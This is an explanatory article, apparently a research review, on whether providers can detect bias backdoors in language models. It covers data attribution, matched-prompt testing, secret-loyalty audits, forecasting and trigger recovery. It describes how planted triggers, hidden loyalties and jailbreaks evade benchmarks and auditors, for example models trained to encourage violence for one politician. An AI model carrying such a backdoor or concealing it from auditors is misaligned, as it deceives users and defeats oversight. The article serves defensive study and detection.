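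Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that the three insecure patterns are common in ordinary code, so a low false positive rate means little unless the test includes many innocent examples of them. It also notes that GPT-4.1 both writes the description and judges the files against it. CodeTracer also relies on honest reports. Someone could cast suspicion on another person's code by inventing a bad completion, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a human reviewer screen the reports first.

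### Can a provider trace a slant in the same way?

CodeTracer searches for training files that resemble the bad output, without examining the poisoned model. This works because insecure code has a recognisable pattern that most files lack. But a similar search of pretraining data for text hostile to a famous person such as Elon Musk would return a huge amount of sincere criticism along with any planted pages, and the two could read exactly alike.

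The search is more promising in fine-tuning data, where fewer examples are likely to mention any one person. If poisoned examples made up a tenth of this data, as they usually did for the hostile chatbot, an engineer searching for the target's name would find them immediately. A careful attacker might need far fewer, but even a hundred hostile answers about the same man would look odd among ordinary examples such as recipes and homework help.

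Other methods use the model itself to estimate which training examples contributed to a bad answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, 2025) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. For the bad answer and for each training example, their method records the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and how that state would have to change for the model to start producing the answer. It then ranks the training examples by how closely their records match the bad answer's. At least 99.9% of the top 100 examples were poisoned, compared with less than 10% for the best older method they tried.

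These examples may have been unusually easy to find, because the team added one kind of poison to a standard set of harmless instructions. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2, an open model, refused harmful requests but complied about 7% of the time if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". As with a slant, a program can't find this behaviour by searching for a telltale word.

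They traced it to the model's preference data, 378,341 pairs of answers with one answer in each pair marked as better. They measured how the model's internal activations differed between the two answers, then ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of that difference matched the unwanted change in behaviour. Ranking the whole set cost about $30, compared with $500 for having a language model read it. Retraining the model without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the harmful answers by 63%, and retraining it with the better and worse labels swapped in those pairs reduced them by 78%.

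This is probably closer to what a provider would get for a slant, with a long list that accounts for most of the behaviour rather than 20 files responsible for it. Thirty thousand pairs are 8% of the data, too many for one person to read carefully. The method also needs the data and a copy of the model from before that stage of training. A provider that downloaded a finished model may have neither.

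*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that its method can trace an answer's style as well as its facts, which makes tracing a hostile tone more plausible. But none of these papers traced a planted slant against a person. The experiments with CodeTracer, Li and colleagues' method and OLMo 2 also all searched data from late in training, which is far smaller than a pretraining set.

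Even a perfect list would not show whether anyone meant to poison the model. The faulty pairs in OLMo 2's data, for example, came from an automated process that mistakenly marked some harmful answers as better. The source of the examples also matters, since a hundred hostile answers from one contractor would be suspicious, but the same number spread across years of forum posts might just reflect public opinion.

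Different tracing methods can also disagree about which training examples mattered. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one kind of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A provider could do this to blame an outside attacker for its own careless training.

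## Can a provider find a backdoor by testing the model's answers?

A provider can test a model before release, whereas complaints begin only after the model has given users biased answers. The hard part of testing is choosing the questions.

### Why benchmarks miss backdoors

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually scored by the share a model gets right. MMLU, one of the best known, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law and US history. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Llama-2-7B, an older and fairly small model, to slant its answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. The clean model scored 46% on MMLU. The backdoored models generally scored within 5 points of that, and those built with one method matched it on average.

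A provider might notice a 5-point drop if it had the clean model's score. But ordinary fine-tuning can also lower a model's score by a few points, so the drop would not indicate a backdoor.

Poisoning during pretraining can change test scores even less. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a clean 1.4-billion-parameter model answered 64.4% of a set of easy science questions correctly, and the poisoned versions answered between 63.5% and 64.4%. All of these models scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options, so that test could not have revealed any damage.

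Benchmarks miss backdoors mainly because few of their questions contain the trigger. If a trigger appears in 1 in 1,000 questions, a benchmark of 10,000 questions contains about ten of them, and getting all ten wrong would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions also don't reveal a slant, because a model that writes hostile text about a politician can still pick the right year for his election.

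### Matched prompts

A provider can write its own questions about subjects where bias would matter and run them on every new version of a model. OpenAI has a test of this kind and, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), said that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its earlier models. A model's overall result can improve even if the model has gained a new bias about one person.

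A tester using a fixed list of questions also needs something to compare the answers with, because a harsh answer may be fair. The tester can use matched prompts, asking the same question twice and changing only a name or topic, as CrowdStrike did when it varied the customer in its tests of DeepSeek-R1.

Suppose a provider wants to know whether its chatbot is unfair to a candidate for mayor. It writes questions such as "What has she done about housing?" and asks each one about the candidate and about a rival with a similar record. An automatic grader marks each answer as negative or not. If 10% of the answers about the rival are negative, how many answers would the provider need to detect a slant that makes 30% of the answers about the candidate negative?

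The usual formula for comparing two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of answers needed for each name:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here *n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04, or 59 answers for each name. Detecting a slant that raised the candidate's rate only to 20% would take 196 answers for each name, and detecting one that raised it to 15% would take about 680. The provider should use many different questions, because 59 answers to a single question would show only how the model handles that question.

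Testing many names creates false alarms. If the provider compares 1,000 pairs of people at the 5% standard, about 50 pairs will fail by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm near 5%, it would need about 180 answers for each name, or 360,000 in total. It could instead run the smaller test first and repeat it with fresh questions for the pairs that failed.

The comparison depends on how well the two candidates are matched. A rival with a worse record should get more negative answers even without a backdoor, and a backdoor that spreads to related names could slant the answers about both candidates. Asking another company's model the same questions helps with both problems, because a real difference in the candidates' records should affect both models' answers.

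Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a much larger matched test, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. The two prompts in a pair are requests for help with opposing political positions, for example Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model had helped both sides with similar depth and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

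A backdoor could easily go unnoticed in these averages. With 150 topics, a model that was completely one-sided about one of them would lose only about 0.7 points, and Anthropic describes even the 3-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as very small. The provider would have to examine each topic separately, with about nine pairs for each. The test also concentrates on US politics and on single answers, so it would probably not reveal hostility towards one businessman.

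Automatic grading makes tests of this size affordable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded for even-handedness, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4's answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A grader like that could miss a backdoor that made a model politely evade requests about one political party.

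### Secret loyalty and what the auditor knows

In automated auditing, the provider gives a language model a goal, such as looking for hidden loyalties, and that model questions the one being tested, reads its answers and follows up on anything odd. Petri, an open-source tool for this, turns short written instructions into multi-turn conversations, and another model scores the transcripts.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how much an auditor has to know before such tests work. They planted a loyalty to one unnamed politician in Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trigger was a user with extreme views who seemed ready to act on them for that politician's benefit. The models then encouraged the user, even towards violence or sabotage.

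All three models had an attack success rate of about 70% on 200 test conversations. They showed the behaviour in at most 2.5% of conversations about the target politician where the user's extreme intent was missing, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. The team made four more 7B models. One was less selective and showed it in 19% of conversations about other politicians. In the other three, poisoned examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data.

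The auditors' knowledge varied by level:

| Level | What the auditor knew |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives |
| 2 | Models can also be secretly loyal to someone |
| 3 | The above, and the trigger, but not whom the model favoured |
| 4 | The politician's name, but not the trigger |

At a fifth level, which the team calls a ceiling and not a realistic audit, the auditor knew both the name and the trigger.

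At every level, the team tried five ways to make a model reveal its loyalty:

- They asked directly whom it served.
- They wrote the first words of its reply, so that it had to finish a sentence about its loyalty. This technique is called prefilling.
- They did the same with a "hidden scratchpad" in which the model appeared to be planning its reply.
- They removed the chat format and had the model continue a text about an assistant with a secret loyalty.
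- They opened a conversation with a question about loyalty and let the model write both sides of the rest.

Each method had ten handwritten prompts per level, and the team ran each prompt three times on each model, giving 30 completions for every combination of model, method and level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged completions that seemed to reveal the loyalty. The team checked all 106 flags by hand and found that 71 were correct.

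The table combines the five methods, so each percentage for a single model and level comes from 150 completions.

| Model | Levels 1 to 3 | Level 4 | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained 1.5B, 7B and 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5B with the loyalty | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 7B with the loyalty | 0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 32B with the loyalty | 0% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| 7B, less selective | 0% | 5.3% | 6.7% |
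| 7B, 12.5% poison | 0% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 7B, 6.25% poison | 0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 7B, 3.125% poison | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

At levels 1 to 3, the seven trained models produced 3,150 completions with no confirmed detections. A method that found nothing in 30 completions could still have a true success rate of up to 11%. For the 150 completions from one model at one level, the upper limit on the success rate is about 2%.

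Knowing the politician's name helped modestly. The three main models revealed the loyalty in 21 of 450 completions at level 4, while the untrained models never did. Questioning the 7B model directly gave the best single result, 5 of 30 completions.

The zeros at the lower levels are partly due to strict grading. The grader was told to count an admission only if it named the right politician, trigger and behaviour. This rule helps exclude false admissions, since models often invent a secret loyalty in response to leading questions. But an auditor at level 1 might well have followed up an answer that contained only the right name, even though the grader would not have counted it. A real auditor would also have no description of the true loyalty to check against, so she would find it much harder to separate the 71 correct flags from the 35 false ones.

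### How Petri did on the same models

Lamerton and Roger also ran 20 Petri audits on each model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, Petri's scores for the trained and untrained models were largely indistinguishable. The 1.5B models' scores were too noisy to compare. A manual check confirmed that the loyalty had not appeared in the conversations at levels 1 to 3.

At the ceiling level, Petri played angry supporters of the politician who were willing to take extreme action. The team labelled these conversations by hand and found the loyal behaviour in 40% of them for the 1.5B model, 50% for the 7B and 40% for the 32B. But the untrained 1.5B model also looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, perhaps because a small model with weak safeguards will help an extremist whichever politician he supports. An auditor without an untrained copy for comparison could have mistaken such help for a backdoor.

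The team got a clearer result by repeating the ceiling tests on the 7B model with four other politicians' names, as in a matched test. With the five handwritten methods, the model gave loyal answers in 18% of completions for the politician it was trained to favor and in 4% to 8% for the others. A Petri audit at level 4 found no meaningful difference between the names, because the auditor did not know the trigger and rarely set it off.

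An auditor could in principle try every plausible politician with every plausible trigger, but Lamerton and Roger point out that this would soon take too many conversations to be practical. With 1,000 names, 100 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, the auditor would need 2 million conversations.

The hostile chatbot from the *ToxScreen* experiments would be easier to trigger, because its trigger is the subject itself and an auditor who knew the name could set it off with any ordinary question about that subject. But its answers would be harder to recognise as a problem, because a harsh paragraph about a businessman may look like a fair opinion, while anyone can recognise encouragement of violence.

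Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each training set and rated how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the training set was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. The poisoned conversations encouraged extreme acts, so they were probably much easier to spot than mildly slanted answers would be.

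### Audits that succeeded

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *AuditBench*, where the auditor had more information. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or scepticism about AI regulation. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It knew that each model had a planted behaviour and could question the model at length. It could submit ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

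With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write up to 100 varied openings at a time, had the audited model continue them as plain text, and returned all the results to the agent. Prefilling by hand did not help, but a tool that generated many varied prefills at once raised the rate to 51.6%.

The agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion by chatting, because those behaviours appear in ordinary answers. Behaviours with a narrow trigger were harder to find. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, which is similar to a bias backdoor. The agent rarely discovered this through chat alone. Another tool had the model write messages as if it were the user, and the model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared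 how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, it found the bias in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 audits of another.

The trigger appeared in the model's own output, so the agent did not have to guess it. Lamerton and Roger's fifth method also had the model write the user's messages, but it revealed nothing at levels 1 to 3. They ran ten fixed prompts three times each, whereas the AuditBench agent could generate many different contexts and investigate whatever came up. The models also differed, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

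Petri's results depend heavily on its starting instructions. When the agent could read summaries of Petri's conversations, its success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. Petri's default instructions mostly describe high-stakes sabotage, which had little to do with many of the planted behaviours. With the summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often and used many of its questions to pursue false leads. The summaries did help with a model that deferred to users even when the users were wrong. The agent identified that behaviour in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 when it relied on chat.

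Success also depended heavily on the training method. It was lowest for models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The average success rate for these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Poisoned fine-tuning examples are usually example conversations too, so these models may be the better guide to a real backdoor. But an attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's data may be unable to add much training against confessing.

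Some audits may have failed because the model rarely showed the behaviour it was supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against an untrained Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the untrained model did. Sheshadri and colleagues' main results come from Llama models, so this screening doesn't show how many of those models rarely showed their behaviour.

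The success rates also don't measure false alarms, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour. A provider auditing its own model would not know whether there was anything to find, and would get up to ten suspicions even if the model were clean. The provider could check each suspicion with matched prompts, which is much easier than coming up with it.

### Forecasting from a small test

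Even a large test contains far fewer queries than a popular chatbot receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating from a small test how badly a model will behave over many more queries. An ordinary test checks whether one answer to each query shows the unwanted behaviour. The method instead estimates each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that an answer to it will show that behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% would usually pass an ordinary test, even though about 1 in 100 answers to it would show the behaviour.

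The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the test. The tester can sample many answers or, if she is looking for one exact text, calculate the probability that the model will produce it.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them: ln(share of queries that score at least *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.
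4. Extend the line. The top query among *n* corresponds to a share of 1/*n*, so its expected score is the *ψ* at which *aψ* + *b* = −ln *n*.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many kinds of data. On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Then −ln *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.18, so the worst query among 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%. Multiplying once more gives a forecast of about 2% for 100,000 queries.

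Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 0.1% would count as accurate if the true value were 1%. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a provider.

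### Does the forecast work for a backdoor?

The forecast assumes that the test queries come from the same mixture as real use. A provider can meet this condition fairly well by testing with a random sample of recent conversations. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the test queries come from a different mixture.

The method also needs risk to rise smoothly from the safest queries to the most dangerous. Requests for dangerous instructions probably behave this way, because some wordings come closer than others to getting past a model's refusals. A backdoor with a strict trigger does not, because the elicitation probability may be 90% with the full trigger but no higher than in a clean model if one word is missing.

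If a trigger appears in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 900 has a 9% chance of containing it. If the sample doesn't contain it, the ten highest scores come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted to them is the same as for a clean model. The provider might then forecast a worst probability of around 2% for 90,000 conversations, as in the example above, even though about nine of those conversations would contain the trigger and have a probability of 90%. If the sample does contain the trigger, the provider can see the high probability directly and needs no forecast.

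Slanted answers are also harder to test for. Jones and colleagues could do most of their tests with little computation by calculating the probability of one exact sentence or keyword. To test for hostility, the provider would have to sample and grade many answers to each query. At 100 answers each, 900 queries would require 90,000 answers. One answer to each of 90,000 different queries would have a better than 99.9% chance of exposing this backdoor, if the grader recognised the slant. By the earlier 3/(*fs*) calculation, a provider looking for a strict trigger would do better to ask many different questions than to sample many answers to a few.

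Forecasting could still help if the trigger is looser, so that related names or partial phrases weakly activate the backdoor. The sample could then contain queries with slightly raised probabilities, and the forecast could extrapolate from them. But a clean model also criticises some people more than others, so the highest scores might come from questions that invite criticism rather than from the backdoor. Jones and colleagues did not test the method on backdoors.

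### What the provider has to guess

Guessing the topic usually helps a provider most. A provider that suspects the right person or company can often find an open slant with a few dozen matched questions, but a list of candidates that included every small business and private individual would be enormous.

A tester who tries to guess the beneficiary will ask different questions. A backdoor that favours a shoe company might appear when a user asks for advice on running, without naming any brand, or when she asks about a rival. A tester who asked only for opinions of the favoured company could miss both. She would do better to list the decisions the company could profit from and test the model's advice on each. This approach has limits too. In the secret-loyalty audits, auditors who knew the favoured politician still had to find the kind of user who set off the behaviour. Trying every word in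 a vocabulary as a trigger would not find that kind of user either.

The provider must also guess the form of the bias, because that determines what the grader looks for. A provider that expects hostility can grade a random sample of conversations for hostile answers without choosing a topic, but the sample must be large. A larger sample will not help if the provider guesses the wrong form. For example, a grader that measured only the tone of DeepSeek-R1's answers about Tibet could have checked thousands of them without finding that the model wrote less secure code for customers there.

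## Can a provider recover the trigger when it has the model's weights?

A provider that tests only a model's answers has to guess the trigger. With the weights, it can attempt *trigger recovery*, which means finding the planted trigger itself, not just flagging the model as suspicious. It can search systematically for inputs that cause the backdoor behaviour, examine the model's internal activations, or compare its weights with those of other models. Researchers have recovered many triggers in these ways, but nearly all were fixed words or phrases, whereas the trigger of a bias backdoor may be a person or a topic.

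### Trying thousands of words

Hughes and colleagues built the chatbots hostile to Elon Musk as part of a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some of the other models stop refusing harmful requests, some label dangerous requests as safe, and some answer everything in a gloomy tone. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase giving the year, a set of phrases for Joe Biden and a Gen-Z writing style. The defender has only the weights and an idea of which behaviour worries her, as in the audits that Hughes and colleagues consider realistic.

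The simplest method tested is a token sweep, which adds each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. In OLMo-3-7B, for example, the trigger that switched off refusals worked on 87% of prompts, more than any other candidate.

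Some of the misses were probably because the backdoor barely worked. Even the strongest gloomy-tone backdoors in OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.3-70B affected only 5% and 8% of answers to triggered prompts, respectively, so a sweep had little to find.

In other models, many harmless-looking tokens had the same effect as the trigger. The team swept Qwen3-4B for a trigger that made it call dangerous requests safe. The trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens had the same effect, so its rank did not help identify it. In the same model, the trigger for switching off refusals ranked 345th. The tokens above it were *jailbreaks*, inputs that get past a model's refusals without any planted backdoor.

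Hughes and colleagues point out that a model with so many jailbreaks is suspicious in itself. But a defender without a clean copy of the model may not know how many are normal. Their examples also come from models trained to drop refusals or mislabel dangerous requests, so it is unclear whether a model trained to be biased against one person would also have unusually many jailbreaks.

### Why gradient search found jailbreaks

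A sweep cannot cover longer triggers because there are too many to try. One small Qwen model has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, which makes about 23 billion possible pairs. Gradient-based search avoids trying them all. It starts with an arbitrary string, calculates which changes would bring the model closer to the unwanted behaviour, makes one of them, and repeats.

The team used this to look for five-token endings that made a model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". They also tried a version that pushed the model's internal activations away from those associated with refusal. Both versions found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. This is unsurprising because the search rewards any string that produces the behaviour, and a model may have far more jailbreaks than triggers.

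Gradient search also did badly in an earlier competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge. According to Khilar, its recall there was about 0.16, which the organisers called comparable to sampling sentences at random.

### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues then looked for an internal difference between the two. They used a number, *B*, that measures how strongly the model's activations point in the direction associated with refusing. *B* depends on both the input and the weights. They calculated how much a small change in the input alters the weights' influence on *B*, and called the largest such effect *σ*. This is the largest singular value of the mixed second derivative ∂²*B*/∂*θ*∂*x*, where *θ* stands for the weights and *x* for the input. They call the method a curvature check because second derivatives describe how a function curves.

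For each candidate *c*, they compare the value with and without it:

*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*(prompt with *c*) / *σ*(prompt without *c*)

When a model refuses a harmful request normally, the refusal depends heavily on certain weights, so *σ* is large. The team proposes that a planted trigger makes the computation bypass those weights, so *σ* falls sharply, while a jailbreak only weakens the refusal. A ratio well below 1 therefore suggests a trigger. In the model with the Biden backdoor, related politicians' names reduced the ratio to between 0.14 and 0.22.

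The team kept candidates that produced the behaviour at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of 0.80 or less. They report that this removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But their plot averages the planted triggers over different backdoors, with only one point per model size, which could hide individual failures. The paper's description of the method also gives a stricter cut-off of 0.70.

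In a blog post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report a more modest result. A search that combined curvature with the refusal measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. They also found that the strength of the refusal direction was almost the same with and without the backdoor in four of six models, so this simpler measurement would not have helped.

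### How much help the sweep had

The team added the true trigger to a list of random tokens, so the sweep was certain to test it. They also inserted every candidate at the position the trigger had occupied in training, either the beginning or the end of the prompt. A real defender would know neither the trigger nor its position. A random draw of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000 would include a one-token trigger only about one time in six.

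She could solve this problem by testing the whole vocabulary, which would take about 23 million answers at 150 prompts per token. A first round with five prompts per token would take only 760,000. If she suspects a gloomy-tone backdoor, she could keep only the tokens that give at least three negative answers out of five. A trigger that works 80% of the time would have a 94% chance of passing. In the team's models, at most 3% of answers were strongly negative without the trigger, and at that rate about 40 harmless tokens would pass by chance. She could then thoroughly test the tokens that passed.

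This works only if the trigger is a single token, or if one of its tokens is enough to set off the backdoor. If the trigger is several tokens that must appear together, adding it to the list gives the sweep an advantage that a real defender couldn't get with any amount of computing.

The team's other warning sign, the shift of up to 10 points on a truthfulness test, has a similar weakness. A provider without a matched clean model would see only the score, not how far the backdoor had shifted it. Backdoors against refusals lowered the score, while those that made answers gloomy or hostile raised it. If a slanted model scored 10 points higher than the previous version, the provider would probably think the model had improved.

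### When the trigger is a person

The sweep is least suited to the hostile chatbot, because that backdoor shows only when the answer discusses Musk. If a tester adds "Musk" to a request for a pancake recipe, the model will probably still write a recipe that expresses no opinion of him. The tester would have to ask about each name on a list instead, which she could do without the weights.

Hughes and colleagues ran the sweep on these models, but they scored the answers with a grader that looked for negativity towards the target. A real defender would not know the target's name. The recoveries they discuss all involve other kinds of backdoor, and they describe this kind as "invisible to token-level input search".

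Other methods have also had trouble finding triggers that have no fixed wording. Khilar describes a 2025 attempt by Qin and colleagues to identify triggers from a model's internal features. In toy models, the method found triggers defined by their meaning, but it failed on more realistic backdoors.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues does not start with a list of candidates. It tries to get the trigger out of the model's memory, because language models can reproduce parts of their training data. It works in four steps:

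1. **Extract memorised text.** The program gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often produces text from its fine-tuning data. The program repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next word.
2. **Isolate candidate strings.** The program groups outputs that share many short sequences of characters. Within each group, it joins sequences found in at least a third of the outputs into longer strings, and it keeps the strings from the largest group.
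3. **Score the candidates.** The program cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. **Test the top ten.** The program checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three measurements. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The second is the randomness of the output, which falls when the trigger forces a particular response. The third is how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes when the candidate trigger is present.

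The team tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated a fixed hateful sentence when triggered, and on six that wrote insecure code. Two of the 41 came from a public website, and the team trained the other 39.

| Planted behaviour | Model family | Backdoors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed sentence | Gemma-3-270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
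| Fixed sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 |

It therefore found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors, or 88%. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar. The reported clean-model results are for the fixed-sentence test, so they do not show how often the insecure-code test would raise a false alarm.

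The scanner often recovered the exact trigger, but it could also detect a backdoor without it. In one Llama model, the trigger fragment "MENT|" set off the backdoor every time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Such a string shows that something is wrong with the model, but not what the attacker planted.

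In two of the five fixed-sentence misses, the second step did not isolate the trigger. In the other three, the third step selected pieces of the hateful sentence, which the models had also memorised, instead of the trigger.

### Does it need to know the planted behaviour?

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Hughes and colleagues argue in their blog post that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. Countless harmless phrases already change an ordinary model's output. For example, "Respond Spanish:" changes the language of its answer. A search for anything that changes the output would find all of these phrases.

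The details of the scanner partly support Hughes and colleagues. Its first two steps don't require any idea of the planted behaviour, but the last one does. To test for the fixed sentence, the scanner runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France, and checks whether the candidate trigger makes the answers resemble one another. To test for insecure code, it runs the model on coding tasks and checks the output with a vulnerability detector. The team also weighted the three measurements differently for the two behaviours. A provider looking for another behaviour would have to design a new final test and might have to reweight the measurements.

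### Slanted answers vary in wording

A model can express hostility to a businessman in many ways, which weakens most of the scanner's signals. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. With the insecure-code backdoors, the output depends on the task, so the rest of the prompt still had some influence on the answer, and the output's randomness fell less than it does with a fixed response.

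A subject trigger would probably weaken the signals further. Even a clean model must attend to Musk's name in a question about him. Putting his name in front of a question about the capital of France should not change the answer "Paris", even in a backdoored model, so the final test for fixed output would find nothing. The provider would need questions about each candidate name and a grader that measured tone.

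The first step, extracting memorised text, looks more promising for bias backdoors. If a model has memorised hundreds of hostile answers about one man, his name might keep appearing in the extracted text, and an engineer could notice it without doing the later steps. Nobody appears to have tried this on a bias backdoor.

The share of poisoned examples would also matter. The team poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples for its own models, and the trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of the extracted texts, depending on the model family and the planted behaviour. If only 1% of the examples were poisoned and the model reproduced them in proportion, about five of the 510 texts would contain the trigger, and the second step could easily miss it because it keeps strings only from the largest group. Memory extraction may also work less well for poison in pretraining data, because web pages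 do not contain the markers that the scanner uses to prompt the model.

Other research suggests that varied wording doesn't always prevent recovery. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) studies backdoors that make answers longer, regardless of the answers' content. It compares two methods, CSO and ML, for *trigger inversion*, a search that works backwards from the effect to an input that causes it. The comparison covers four models with up to 12 billion parameters.

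| Trigger | CSO | ML |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "seriously" (one token) | 10 of 10 in every test | 10 of 10 in every test |
| "Briefly" (two tokens) | 14 to 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| "Tell me seriously" (three tokens) | 24 to 30 of 30 | 7 to 19 of 30 |

The totals are 10, 20 and 30, so these are probably counts of tokens recovered over ten runs, not of complete triggers. "24 of 30" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the whole phrase was correct in 80% of runs. *CSO-LLM* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that classify text. Older methods sometimes recovered a one-token trigger but did much worse than CSO on the three-token one.

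A provider could try the same kind of search for a hostile slant, since tone, like length, can be measured automatically. But the triggers in these experiments were still fixed words. A search for the words that make answers most negative would also find many that do so in a clean model, such as the names of war criminals.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method compares the suspected model's weights with those of clean models fine-tuned from the same base model, without ever running the suspected model. Fine-tuning a model to react to "Quartz ledger" must change how its early layers respond to some of the tokens in that phrase, so the method looks for the token with the most unusual change.

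For each token *k*, the method multiplies the token's internal representation in the base model, *x*(*k*), by Δ*W*, the difference between the suspected model's weights and those of a clean fine-tuned model. The size of the result, *S*(*k*), measures how much the two models differ in their response to that token. *S*(*k*) alone is nearly useless for finding the trigger, because any fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens more than others. The *S* values from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

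The method therefore compares pairs of clean models in the same way to find the normal average *m*(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) for each token. It then calculates a standard score:

*z*(*k*) = (*S*(*k*) − *m*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

It repeats this for several layers, takes each token's highest score, and returns the top-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. For the "Quartz ledger" backdoor, it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

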